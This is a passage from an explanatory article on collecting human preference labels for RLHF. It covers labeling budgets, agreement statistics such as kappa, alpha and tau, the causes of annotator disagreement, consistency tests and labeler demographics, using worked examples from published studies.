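More than a quarter of the larger dataset's labels are wrong, but a reward model learns from all the comparisons together. If one labeler wrongly prefers a rambling answer about stains and others correctly prefer short answers about rust, paint and candle wax, the mistake mostly cancels out. The larger dataset also covers three times as many prompts. Stiennon and colleagues knew that combining several people's answers would make their labels more reliable, but they usually collected one label per comparison to get as many labels as possible. This is still common. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four judgments per comparison and kept one at random, to imitate typical RLHF data collection.

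Experiments on simpler tasks support the choice. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, used 12,000 labels either to label 12,000 examples once each or to label 4,000 examples three times each and take the majority vote. They trained three models of very different sizes on four tasks, which included recognizing offensive posts and answering questions about news articles. Models trained with one label per example scored higher every time. The average score was 81.5 against 80.4 for offensive posts, and 58.7 against 56.9 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

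*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) adds that labeling many examples once, rather than fewer examples several times, is better when examples are cheap, labels are expensive, and workers are accurate enough. Preference data usually meets the cost condition because a model can generate new completions at almost no cost. It may not when prompts are scarce, such as real medical questions in a language with few users.

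Chen and colleagues also tried a compromise. They had people label 10,000 examples once, trained a model on them, and picked the 1,000 examples whose labels differed most from the model's predictions. Two more people then labeled each of those, which used the remaining 2,000 labels. This did about as well as the best automatic methods for handling wrong labels, and slightly better than spreading all the labels evenly. It is riskier for preference rankings than for factual questions, because an unexpected label may reflect the labeler's unusual tastes rather than a mistake. Two more votes would usually overrule the labeler in either case, so the developer would be paying to remove minority preferences along with mistakes.

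*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how quickly additional judgments lose their value. It used three collections in which several people had labeled the same items, and tested how well a model could predict the whole panel's votes after seeing some of them. In one collection, the first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.58 and the next by only 0.22. The pattern was similar in the other two. In all 15 cases tested with a fixed budget, spreading votes across items did better than concentrating them, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

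### When an evaluation needs many people per item

Developers also collect judgments to find out which of two models is better, and studies appear to disagree about how many labels each example should get for this purpose. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, proved that the best way to find the more accurate of two models that answer yes-or-no questions is to label many examples once each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found in experiments that having one person rate each document ranked systems more consistently than having two people rate each of half as many documents. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items.

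Part of the explanation is that these studies measured different things. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated people's answers to questions such as whether a comment is toxic, along with the answers of two models. One model answered exactly as the people did, and the other had random noise added. They then varied the number of items and of raters per item to see when a test could reliably tell the two models apart. Korn and Welty (2026) summarize the results in *Building better AI benchmarks*. More items help most if the goal is to match the majority's answer, while more raters, often more than ten per item, help most if the goal is to match the spread of opinion.

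Suppose 55% of people would call one comment toxic and 95% would call another toxic. The majority considers both toxic, and a few raters on each of many comments are enough to measure how often a model agrees with the majority. But a developer has to ask a fair number of people about each comment to learn that opinion is divided on the first and nearly unanimous on the second. With three raters, even the second comment will get a split vote about 14% of the time.

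These simulations treated every rating as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling real raters together with their habits. In a collection of social media comments rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The best number of raters per item also depended on the data. For matching the majority's answer, it was one per comment in that collection, but 40 per conversation in a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety. A pilot on the developer's own data is therefore a better guide than a general rule.

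None of these studies trained a reward model on preference rankings, and the answer for training could be different. A reasonable plan for 30,000 judgments would be to have one labeler judge each of 27,000 sets and ten labelers judge each of another 300, chosen at random. This would cover only 9% fewer sets than collecting one judgment per set, and the developer could measure how much labelers disagreed on each of the 300. The developer should also keep all ten judgments, because *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) found that models trained only on majority labels give miscalibrated probabilities, which do not match how often people choose each answer.

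### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two labelers choose the same completion. It is easy to understand, but two people who toss coins also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. To find chance agreement, the developer multiplies the two labelers' rates of choosing each answer, then adds the products. Suppose the labelers agree on 73% of comparisons. If each chooses each answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46. If both choose one answer 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.16.

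The same judgments can produce different values of kappa, depending on how the answers are recorded. Suppose two labelers compare an old model with a new one, each prefers the new one 80% of the time, and they agree on 73% of comparisons. If the developer records their answers as "old" and "new", kappa is 0.16. If the developer puts the models on random sides and records the answers as "left" and "right", each answer is about equally common and kappa is 0.46. The higher figure compares the labelers' agreement with the 50% expected from coin tosses, while the lower one compares it with the 68% expected if each labeler chose the new model at random 80% of the time. A published kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers recorded the answers.

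Developers can also use kappa to estimate how many more judgments an evaluation needs when several people judge the same completions. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, if one model wins 56% of the comparisons in a pilot, a developer needs about 731 judgments to confirm that it is better. (The pilot has only 50 judgments, so the true win rate could easily be 50%.) If three people judge each set of completions, their votes partly repeat each other. When two models are closely matched, K votes on one set give about as much information as K / (1 + (K − 1)κ) votes on separate sets. With a kappa of 0.46, three votes count as about 1.6, so the developer would need about 1,400 judgments instead of 731.

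Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, which makes little sense when labelers also record how strongly they prefer a completion. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. The common quadratic version squares the distance between two ratings. On a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", "A much better" and "A slightly better" are one step apart, for a penalty of 1. "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are two steps apart, for a penalty of 4, and the two ends of the scale are four steps apart, for a penalty of 16. The developer divides the average penalty between two labelers' ratings of the same comparison by the average penalty between their ratings of different comparisons, then subtracts the result from 1. If the averages are 2.2 and 3.0, weighted kappa is 1 − 2.2/3.0, or 0.27.

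Cohen's kappa compares two people who have judged the same items, but a real project may have dozens of labelers who have each judged a different selection. Krippendorff's alpha can handle this, and also lets the developer choose how heavily to penalize each kind of disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The following invented example has three labelers, one of whom skipped a comparison.

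| Comparison | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Labeler 3 | Pairs of labelers who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | B | B | (skipped) | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | B | B | A | 2 of 3 |

The observed disagreement is the average of the last column, with each comparison counted once for every label it received, or (3 × 0 + 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 2/3) / 11 = 4/11. To calculate chance disagreement, the developer pools all 11 labels and draws two. There are six As and five Bs, so 30 of the 55 possible draws contain one of each, which is 6/11. Alpha is 1 − (4/11) / (6/11), or 0.33. Two labelers who judged the same comparison chose the same answer six times out of ten, but alpha is much lower because guessing would have produced much of that agreement.

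### A ranking entered upside down

For whole rankings, the usual measure is Kendall's tau. For each pair of completions, the developer checks whether two labelers put them in the same order. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones, and random rankings average 0. (A variant called tau-b allows for ties.)

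Suppose three labelers rank the four answers about the wine stain. The first enters A, B, C, D. The second enters A, B, D, C, perhaps because an explanation with no advice seems less useful than bad advice. The third agrees with the first but thinks 1 means worst. She gives A a 4, B a 3, C a 2 and D a 1, and the software, which treats 1 as best, stores her ranking as D, C, B, A.

| Labelers | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in opposite orders | Tau |
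|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| First and third | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| Second and third | 1 | 5 | −0.67 |

The third labeler's results stand out. Someone who ranked at random would have an average tau near 0 with colleagues over many sets, and someone with unusual tastes would usually agree with them about the worst answers. A single tau of −1 is only weak evidence against guessing, because one in 24 random rankings of four answers exactly reverses a colleague's. But if her tau averages about −0.7 over ten sets, she is almost certainly not guessing.

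Her answers also suggest that she read the ranking scale backwards, because she put the hot dryer first and probably no one wants that advice for a wine stain. Including one plainly terrible answer in a completion set therefore helps catch this mistake. If she had reversed only the sets that contained both a long answer and a short one, the developer should instead suspect that she prefers short answers.

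The mistake also damages the consensus. The first labeler ranks C above D and the second ranks D above C, so the third decides their order.

| Pair | Votes as stored | Votes as the third labeler meant them |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A wins 2–1 | A wins 3–0 |
| A or C | A wins 2–1 | A wins 3–0 |
| A or D | A wins 2–1 | A wins 3–0 |
| B or C | B wins 2–1 | B wins 3–0 |
| B or D | B wins 2–1 | B wins 3–0 |
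| C or D | D wins 2–1 | C wins 2–1 |

The majority now prefers the answer that would ruin the shirt to one that is merely useless. The other five majority preferences are unchanged, but all of them look disputed. Average agreement between two labelers is 33% in the stored rankings and 89% in the rankings they intended, so a developer who looked only at the stored average might conclude that people disagree widely about laundry.

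Asking the third labeler about her rankings is better than automatically deleting or reversing them, because she may have noticed the mistake halfway through and ranked the later sets correctly. An interface where people drag the best answer to the top, with the word "best" beside it, would make the mistake much less likely.

### Comparing published agreement figures

Most large projects publish some measure of agreement. Two of the best-known public datasets are MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 comparisons, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, in which three to five people judged each of about 12,000. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures for both.

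| Project | Who judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Labelers with each other | Agreement rate | 72% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training labelers with each other | Agreement rate | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Separate labelers who took no screening test | Agreement rate | 77.3% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | Agreement rate | about 63% |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Doctoral students with each other | Agreement rate, with ties as a third answer | 77–80% |
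| MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Annotators with each other | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| Omni-Reward, 2025 | Doctoral students with each other | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.701 |

The figures in this table are not directly comparable. Converting them to the same measure helps a little. If both answers are equally common, 72.6% is a kappa of about 0.45 and 63% is about 0.26, so MultiPref's 0.268 is closer to the other results than it looks. But the studies also recorded different kinds of answers. The MultiPref annotators could choose a tie or a slight preference, and *ResponseRank* counted about 26% of their judgments as ties, after some filtering by length. When Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement with researchers, they left out comparisons on which someone had no preference, which removes many of the hardest cases. HelpSteer2's annotators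 scored each completion from 1 to 5 instead of directly choosing the one they preferred, and the researchers subtracted the scores.

The labelers also differ between datasets. For each MultiPref comparison, two judges had a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two were ordinary crowdworkers, so some disagreement may reflect differences in subject knowledge. The three Omni-Reward annotators had co-written the paper and judged each pair by a specific written criterion. Agreement measured on the original public version of HelpSteer2 would be inflated, because that version leaves out samples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues put those samples back.

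Even the two InstructGPT figures are hard to compare. Labelers who had taken no screening test agreed with each other almost five percentage points more often than those who had passed it, and Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why. Screening may have selected people who noticed more problems and weighed them differently. But the unscreened labelers also produced no training data, so they may have judged easier completions.

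The reported agreement rate can depend on how many labelers judge each comparison. Suppose each labeler independently has an 84% chance of choosing the more popular answer on every comparison. Two labelers will agree 73% of the time, three will all agree 60% of the time, and four will all agree 50% of the time. A project with two labelers per comparison could therefore report 73% agreement, while a project with four could report that its labelers disagreed on half of all comparisons, even if the labelers in both projects were equally likely to choose the more popular answer.

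Agreement may depend most on which completions are being compared. In the summary project, the same two researchers, applying the same standard, agreed about 80% of the time when they compared a model's summary with a human-written one, and about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model trained on feedback. Labelers agreed with each other on about 69% of pairs from an early model and about 60% of pairs from a later one trained on their feedback, although the second figure has a margin of six points. As a model improves, its answers tend to differ in smaller ways, so agreement may fall even if the labelers are as careful as before. A developer can tell whether the labelers have changed or only the answers have by repeating a few hundred old completion sets in each new round.

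## Finding out why labelers disagree

An agreement rate shows how often labelers disagree but not why. Not all disagreements call for clearer instructions, but people often assume that somebody misunderstood the task and make the instructions more specific until agreement rises. If most labelers rank the detailed wine-stain answer A above the one-line answer B, but one labeler puts B first, her ranking has at least five possible causes.

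| Cause | What happened | Would she choose B again? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | She dragged the wrong answer to the top | Probably not | A chance to check her ranking |
| A misread instruction | She thought "helpful" meant "brief" | Yes | A clearer definition |
| An unclear prompt | She imagined somebody in a restaurant | Probably | More context |
| A difference in taste or values | She understood the task and would rather receive B | Yes | Nothing needs fixing |
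| No settled opinion | Both answers seemed fine and she had to pick one | About half the time | Permission to declare a tie |

Only the slip and the misread instruction are the labeler's mistakes. Asking her to rank the answers again may expose a slip or an unsettled opinion, but the other three causes can produce the same ranking every time. To tell those three apart, the developer has to find out what she was thinking.

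In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) also separate systematic causes, which a model could learn to predict, from random ones. They point out that causes interact, so a text that is clear for one task may be ambiguous for another. The wine question, for example, is clear enough for a toxicity ranking, because a completion's toxicity doesn't depend on where the person with the stained shirt is.

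The share of disagreements caused by mistakes also depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labeling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. If annotators count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and one gets a different total from the rest, that annotator has probably miscounted. Annotators identifying sexist language have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll want developers to preserve the resulting disagreement, though they note that annotators also make ordinary mistakes on subjective tasks. Ranking completions involves both kinds of judgment, because a labeler may have to judge a factual claim, such as whether a hot dryer sets a wine stain, as well as a subjective question, such as whether the answer is too long.

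### Ten causes in two public datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where at least three people had judged each pair of completions. They studied diverging preferences, meaning pairs on which people preferred opposite completions and at least one preference was more than slight. HelpSteer2's labelers had scored each completion separately, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a strong one. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Labelers strongly preferred opposite completions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, which is hard to explain by indifference.

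The researchers read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Told to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
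| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Rejecting physical punishment of pets, or listing "acceptable" kinds | 16% | 0% |
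| Capabilities | Declining an oddly typed sum, or attempting it | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Helping with a video game about overthrowing the US government, or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of objecting to a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | An answer contains a false statement or breaks down | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair could have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or an unclear prompt, and that most come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. If so, developers would usually be wrong to treat a disagreement as a misunderstanding.

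The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts and did not ask the annotators. Their list has no category for annotators who misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button, and the coders could hardly have identified such mistakes from the completions alone. The "errors" category covers errors in the completions, which annotators may overlook or consider unimportant. Suppose one completion is long and contains a wrong date, and the other is short and correct. A coder can list both verbosity and errors, but an annotator who chose the short completion may have noticed the date, may like short answers, or may have thought the instructions called for brevity.

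The coders agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical lists of causes counted as agreement. With partial credit for overlapping lists, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. So the coders noticed similar differences between completions, but they could all have been wrong about which difference mattered to the annotator. With only 50 pairs, a share of 14% also has a margin of error of about ten points, so errors may be no more common in HelpSteer2 than in MultiPref.

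A developer can learn more by looking at all of one labeler's choices together. The 189 people who annotated MultiPref judged an average of 225 pairs each. Someone who chose the shorter completion nearly every time must have had a consistent reason, such as personal taste or a misread instruction. Someone who chose it half the time probably had other reasons, even on pairs where a coder would attribute the disagreement to verbosity.

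### Asking people to judge their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked annotators to explain their labels. The task was simpler than ranking. Four people read a premise and a statement, and decided whether the premise made the statement true, made it false or left it open. They could choose more than one label and wrote a sentence to explain each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations for the same items, including their own, with names removed. They judged whether each explanation made sense, but did not have to agree on a final answer.

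In one example, the premise was that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for an advertising insert, and the statement was that inserts could cost as much as $5. One annotator had marked the statement true, explaining only "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." In the second round, all four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected this explanation. Another annotator had marked the statement false and later changed their mind, although two colleagues still found that annotator's explanation reasonable.

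The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. By this test, 129 of the 878 different labels on the 500 items were errors. Removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. If every item had a single correct label, the average should have fallen to 1. Errors therefore accounted for about a third of the labels beyond one per item, and people still accepted their explanations for the rest.

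That share would probably be different for preference rankings. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used only items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and disagreement about logic differs from disagreement about tone. Some annotators may also have abandoned a reasonable label because a colleague's explanation sounded better. Still, the method can separate mistakes from lasting differences without forcing anyone to compromise. It also records people's reasons while they are labeling, which is better evidence than someone else's later reconstruction. The main drawback is the time it takes. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, so a developer would probably use the method only on a sample of rankings.

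### Labelers who disagree with themselves

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues from 2025, who found annotators inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of response and argue that developers should check whether an answer expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others.

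| Response | What it means | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but has to answer | Widely different ratings of the same simple item | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Different answers when the wording changes | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
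| Measurement artifact | The answer comes from confusion, inattention or the design of the task | A high rating for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real value or taste, though it may not be firm | Similar answers under different conditions | Use it for training and preserve differences between people |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests for non-attitudes and constructed preferences. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, or compare a person's judgments on several items about the same value.

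They applied the first test to PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored chatbots' replies. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

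These numbers don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. They also classified the cases by reading the texts, as Zhang and colleagues had done. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic remarks as non-attitudes, but they had treated generic content as a sign of a non-attitude, so this result is partly circular. People were also rating replies within conversations, so the same friendly sentence may have been more welcome in some places than in others.

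The rewording test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to increase a nuclear reactor's power while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a similar request that mentioned suppressing its automatic shutdown.

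But the average ratings of these two reactor prompts also differed by 15 points, so many people may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers did not. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

### What happened without the inconsistent labelers

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent people, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They used a different measure of consistency for this result. They sorted the prompts in *PluriHarms* into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings were no more alike within a theme than across themes.

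The researchers then repeatedly drew five people from the whole group, the more consistent half, or the less consistent half, and compared their majority votes on whether each prompt scored above 50. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so treating the inconsistency as random noise would miss that the less consistent half tended to be more lenient.

It is unclear how they arrived at 18.6%. According to their appendix, the majority changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The percentage may combine the two counts, in which case removing inconsistent people had a smaller effect than the figure suggests.

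The measure can also penalize careful judgment. Someone who rates a question about how schools store grades as harmless and a request for one child's personal details as very harmful will look less consistent on privacy than someone who rates everything about privacy at 80. The experiment shows that a developer's choice of whom to exclude can change the verdict on a prompt, but not that the people who remained were right or that the others had no real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model. Labelers rated prompts, so the percentage may not apply to completions.

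### What a repeat test can miss

A repeat test compares a labeler's answers only with her own earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". If she always applies that meaning, she will choose the same answers next month and pass the test. Her choices express a real preference, but it is about informativeness rather than the quality the developer asked her to judge.

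To catch this, the developer needs an example where the two meanings lead to different choices. Among the wine-stain answers, C is informative but gives no advice, while B gives brief advice. A labeler who ranks C above B may be ranking by how informative the answers are. It would also help to ask her directly what she took the criterion to mean, and the researchers recommend interviews for this.

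The test can also reject weak preferences that are real. Suppose a labeler prefers A to B 75% of the time, depending on what she happens to notice. If she judges the pair twice, independently, she will make the same choice both times with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. She looks unreliable, but her choices still contain information. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this kind of variation, and over many judgments it would score A higher than B.

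Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for many constructed preferences. They object that the formula does not distinguish such a person from one with no preference, or from one whose choice depends on wording or screen position. They recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per labeler. But with 20 comparisons, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so someone who repeats 62.5% of their choices is hard to distinguish from someone who chooses at random. Telling them apart reliably would take about 100 comparisons. A small repeat test can therefore identify labelers who answer almost at random, but it is a poor reason to discard those with weak preferences.

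### Adding context or discussing the disagreement

Labelers should be unsure how to judge an unclear item, but labelers who differ in taste may each be quite sure of their judgment. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) used this difference to choose a remedy for each item. They asked people for the lowest and highest ratings they would accept, instead of a single rating. If two people rating a comment's toxicity from 0 to 10 both answer "2 to 8", the comment is probably unclear. If one answers "1 to 2" and the other "7 to 8", they disagree. Wide ranges often overlap by chance, so Chen and Zhang corrected their measure of disagreement for width.

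They tested the idea by having people rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. For the unclear items, they added context, such as the comment that someone was replying to. For the disputed items, small groups discussed their ratings in a chat room and wrote a guideline for later annotators.

| Remedy | Items | Change for word pairs | Change for comments |
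|---|---|---|---|
| Adding context | The tenth with the widest ranges | Ranges narrowed by 21.4% | Ranges narrowed by 25.7% |
| Adding guidelines from discussions | The tenth with the most disagreement | Disagreement fell by 22.2% | Disagreement fell by 11.2% |

The remedies probably caused only part of the improvement, because a tenth of 50 items is only five, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to get less extreme scores when people rate them again. Adding context to every item also increased disagreement slightly, by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments, possibly because people who understand a comment better can become surer of opposite opinions about it. A ranking screen could collect similar information by letting labelers mark neighboring completions they would accept in either order.

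Discussion had a larger effect in OpenAI's 2020 summary project, where researchers agreed on 65–80% of comparisons when they judged alone and about 95% when they discussed them. A rise from 73% to 95% agreement between two people means that at least one of them changed their choice on 22 of every 100 comparisons. The 95% figure does not show how many of these changes corrected an oversight and how many were concessions, perhaps to a more senior colleague.

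The researchers had been discussing disagreements since the start of the project but still often disagreed when working alone. Discussion evidently did not give them a complete set of rules for new cases. Much of the increase in agreement must have been specific to the comparisons they discussed. Similarly, the groups in Lee and colleagues' experiment agreed less each time they moved on to new chatbot replies.

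To find out whether a discussion clarified the task, a developer can have each labeler privately rank the same completions again, and then some new ones. Labelers who only gave in to the others may return to their first choices, and their agreement on new completions should barely improve. The developer can also give any rule from the discussion to labelers who were not there. If they agree with each other more when they use the rule, it at least makes sense to outsiders.

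Even when a new rule resolves a disagreement, the labelers may not have been wrong before it. In the practice task that Chen and Zhang gave their groups, people compared the sizes of circular objects and disagreed about whether thickness counted. According to the instructions, a guideline to count thickness or to ignore it would be valid. Such a rule defines "bigger" for the task, much as a developer might define "helpful".

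Such rules can also produce agreement of little use. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television shows by how violent they were and concentrated on getting their annotators to agree. The annotators agreed, but the categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* together with *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime, which few viewers would have done.

### Working through one case

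This invented example combines these methods. Six labelers rank the same 50 completion sets for helpfulness, including the four wine-stain answers. On average, a pair of labelers agrees on 65% of comparisons.

The developer first calculates agreement for each pair of labelers and each completion set, then looks for three patterns. An outlying labeler disagrees with everyone else across many sets. A troublesome completion set divides labelers who agree on most others. A split across the whole task produces groups whose members agree with each other but not with members of other groups.

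| Labelers | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 with each other | 84% |
| 4 and 5 with each other | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 with 4 and 5 | 66% |
| 6 with the other five | 50% |

The overall average of 65% doesn't show which labelers disagree or on which sets. Labeler 6 is the outlier, and labelers 4 and 5 differ from the first three on many sets, usually by preferring shorter completions. The wine-stain set is troublesome because labelers 1 and 2, who nearly always agree, rank A and B in opposite orders.

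**Repeating some items** can show whether a labeler is consistent. Two weeks later, everyone judges 20 of the comparisons again, mixed in with new ones. Labelers 1 to 5 make the same choice about 17 times out of 20. Labeler 6 does so only 11 times. Someone who normally repeats 80% of his choices would match that few only about 1% of the time, so labeler 6 probably doesn't just have a steady but unusual taste. For larger projects, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

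The developer asks all six labelers to explain a few choices, including some on which everyone agreed, since people can agree for a bad reason. Labeler 6 explains that his phone displays only the first lines of each completion, so he has been guessing about the rest. Labeler 4 writes that she was told to prefer short answers, although the instructions were only to mark down rambling ones. Labeler 5 understood the instructions and would rather read one line than ten, so what had looked like a taste she shared with labeler 4 was partly labeler 4's misreading. For the wine stain, labeler 1 imagined someone at home and labeler 2 imagined someone in a restaurant.

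The developer shares the labelers' reasons without names, has everyone rank the disputed sets again in private, and only then holds a call to discuss the disagreements. Labeler 4 sees her mistake and changes several rankings. Labeler 5 changes none, and the developer does not press her. Labelers 1 and 2 agree that the prompt supports both of their readings.

The developer fixes the screen for labeler 6 and adds two sentences to the instructions: "Unless the prompt says otherwise, assume that the user is at home. A shorter answer is better only if you would rather receive it." The first sentence settles where the user is, which the prompt left open. The second corrects labeler 4's misreading without telling labeler 5 what to like. For prompts where the user's situation matters more, it would be better to add the missing context than to make labelers assume it.

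The original labelers rank the affected sets again, and the developer keeps their first rankings for reference. To test the new instructions, the developer also recruits new labelers and randomly gives half of them the old instructions and half the new ones. Both halves use the corrected screen and rank the same sets, including some that the original labelers never discussed. Suppose agreement is 70% with the old instructions and 77% with the new ones. Because the labelers were assigned at random, the developer can reasonably attribute the difference to the new instructions if there are enough labelers and comparisons.

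The developer should compare the 77% agreement between labelers with how often labelers agree with themselves. Labelers 1 to 5 repeated 85% of their choices, so if the new labelers are about as consistent, even people with the same tastes would agree only about 85% of the time. Other misunderstandings may explain part of the remaining eight-point gap, but part of it comes from people like labeler 5. More rules about length could reduce the gap, but her rankings would then no longer show which answers she would rather receive.

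## Who the labelers are and whose preferences they represent

Some disagreement remains after a developer clears up misunderstandings, so the results depend on who the labelers are. Labeler 5 in the last example would rather read one line than ten. The reward model would learn to favor short answers if most of the team were like her and detailed answers if nobody were, though the labelers might agree closely with each other in either case.

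### The people behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues sent their team of about 40 contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people answered. Of the 18 who gave a nationality, four were Filipino (22%), four Bangladeshi (22%) and three American (17%). The other seven were Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean. About three quarters of all respondents were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree.

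More than half the team did not answer, so the true mix could be quite different. The published results also omit religion, politics and how many rankings each person produced.

A more varied team of labelers would still have judged a narrow set of requests. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, who had been admitted from a waitlist that started with OpenAI employees. More than 96% of the data was in English. The researchers also wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

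OpenAI said that laws kept it from hiring labelers by demographic criteria, but it did not name those laws. Few companies have since published as much about their labelers as OpenAI did. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, by Xu, Santosh and Plank, cites a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis which found that the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

### Background and judgments of toxicity and safety

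In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 American crowdworkers rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, a dialect that people often mistake for offensive speech, and five merely contained swear words. The researchers asked for personal reactions and gave no definition of toxicity. The table shows how the crowdworkers' traits related to how offensive they found the five prejudiced posts.

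| Trait | Correlation with offensiveness rating | Share of the variation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 20% |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 14% |
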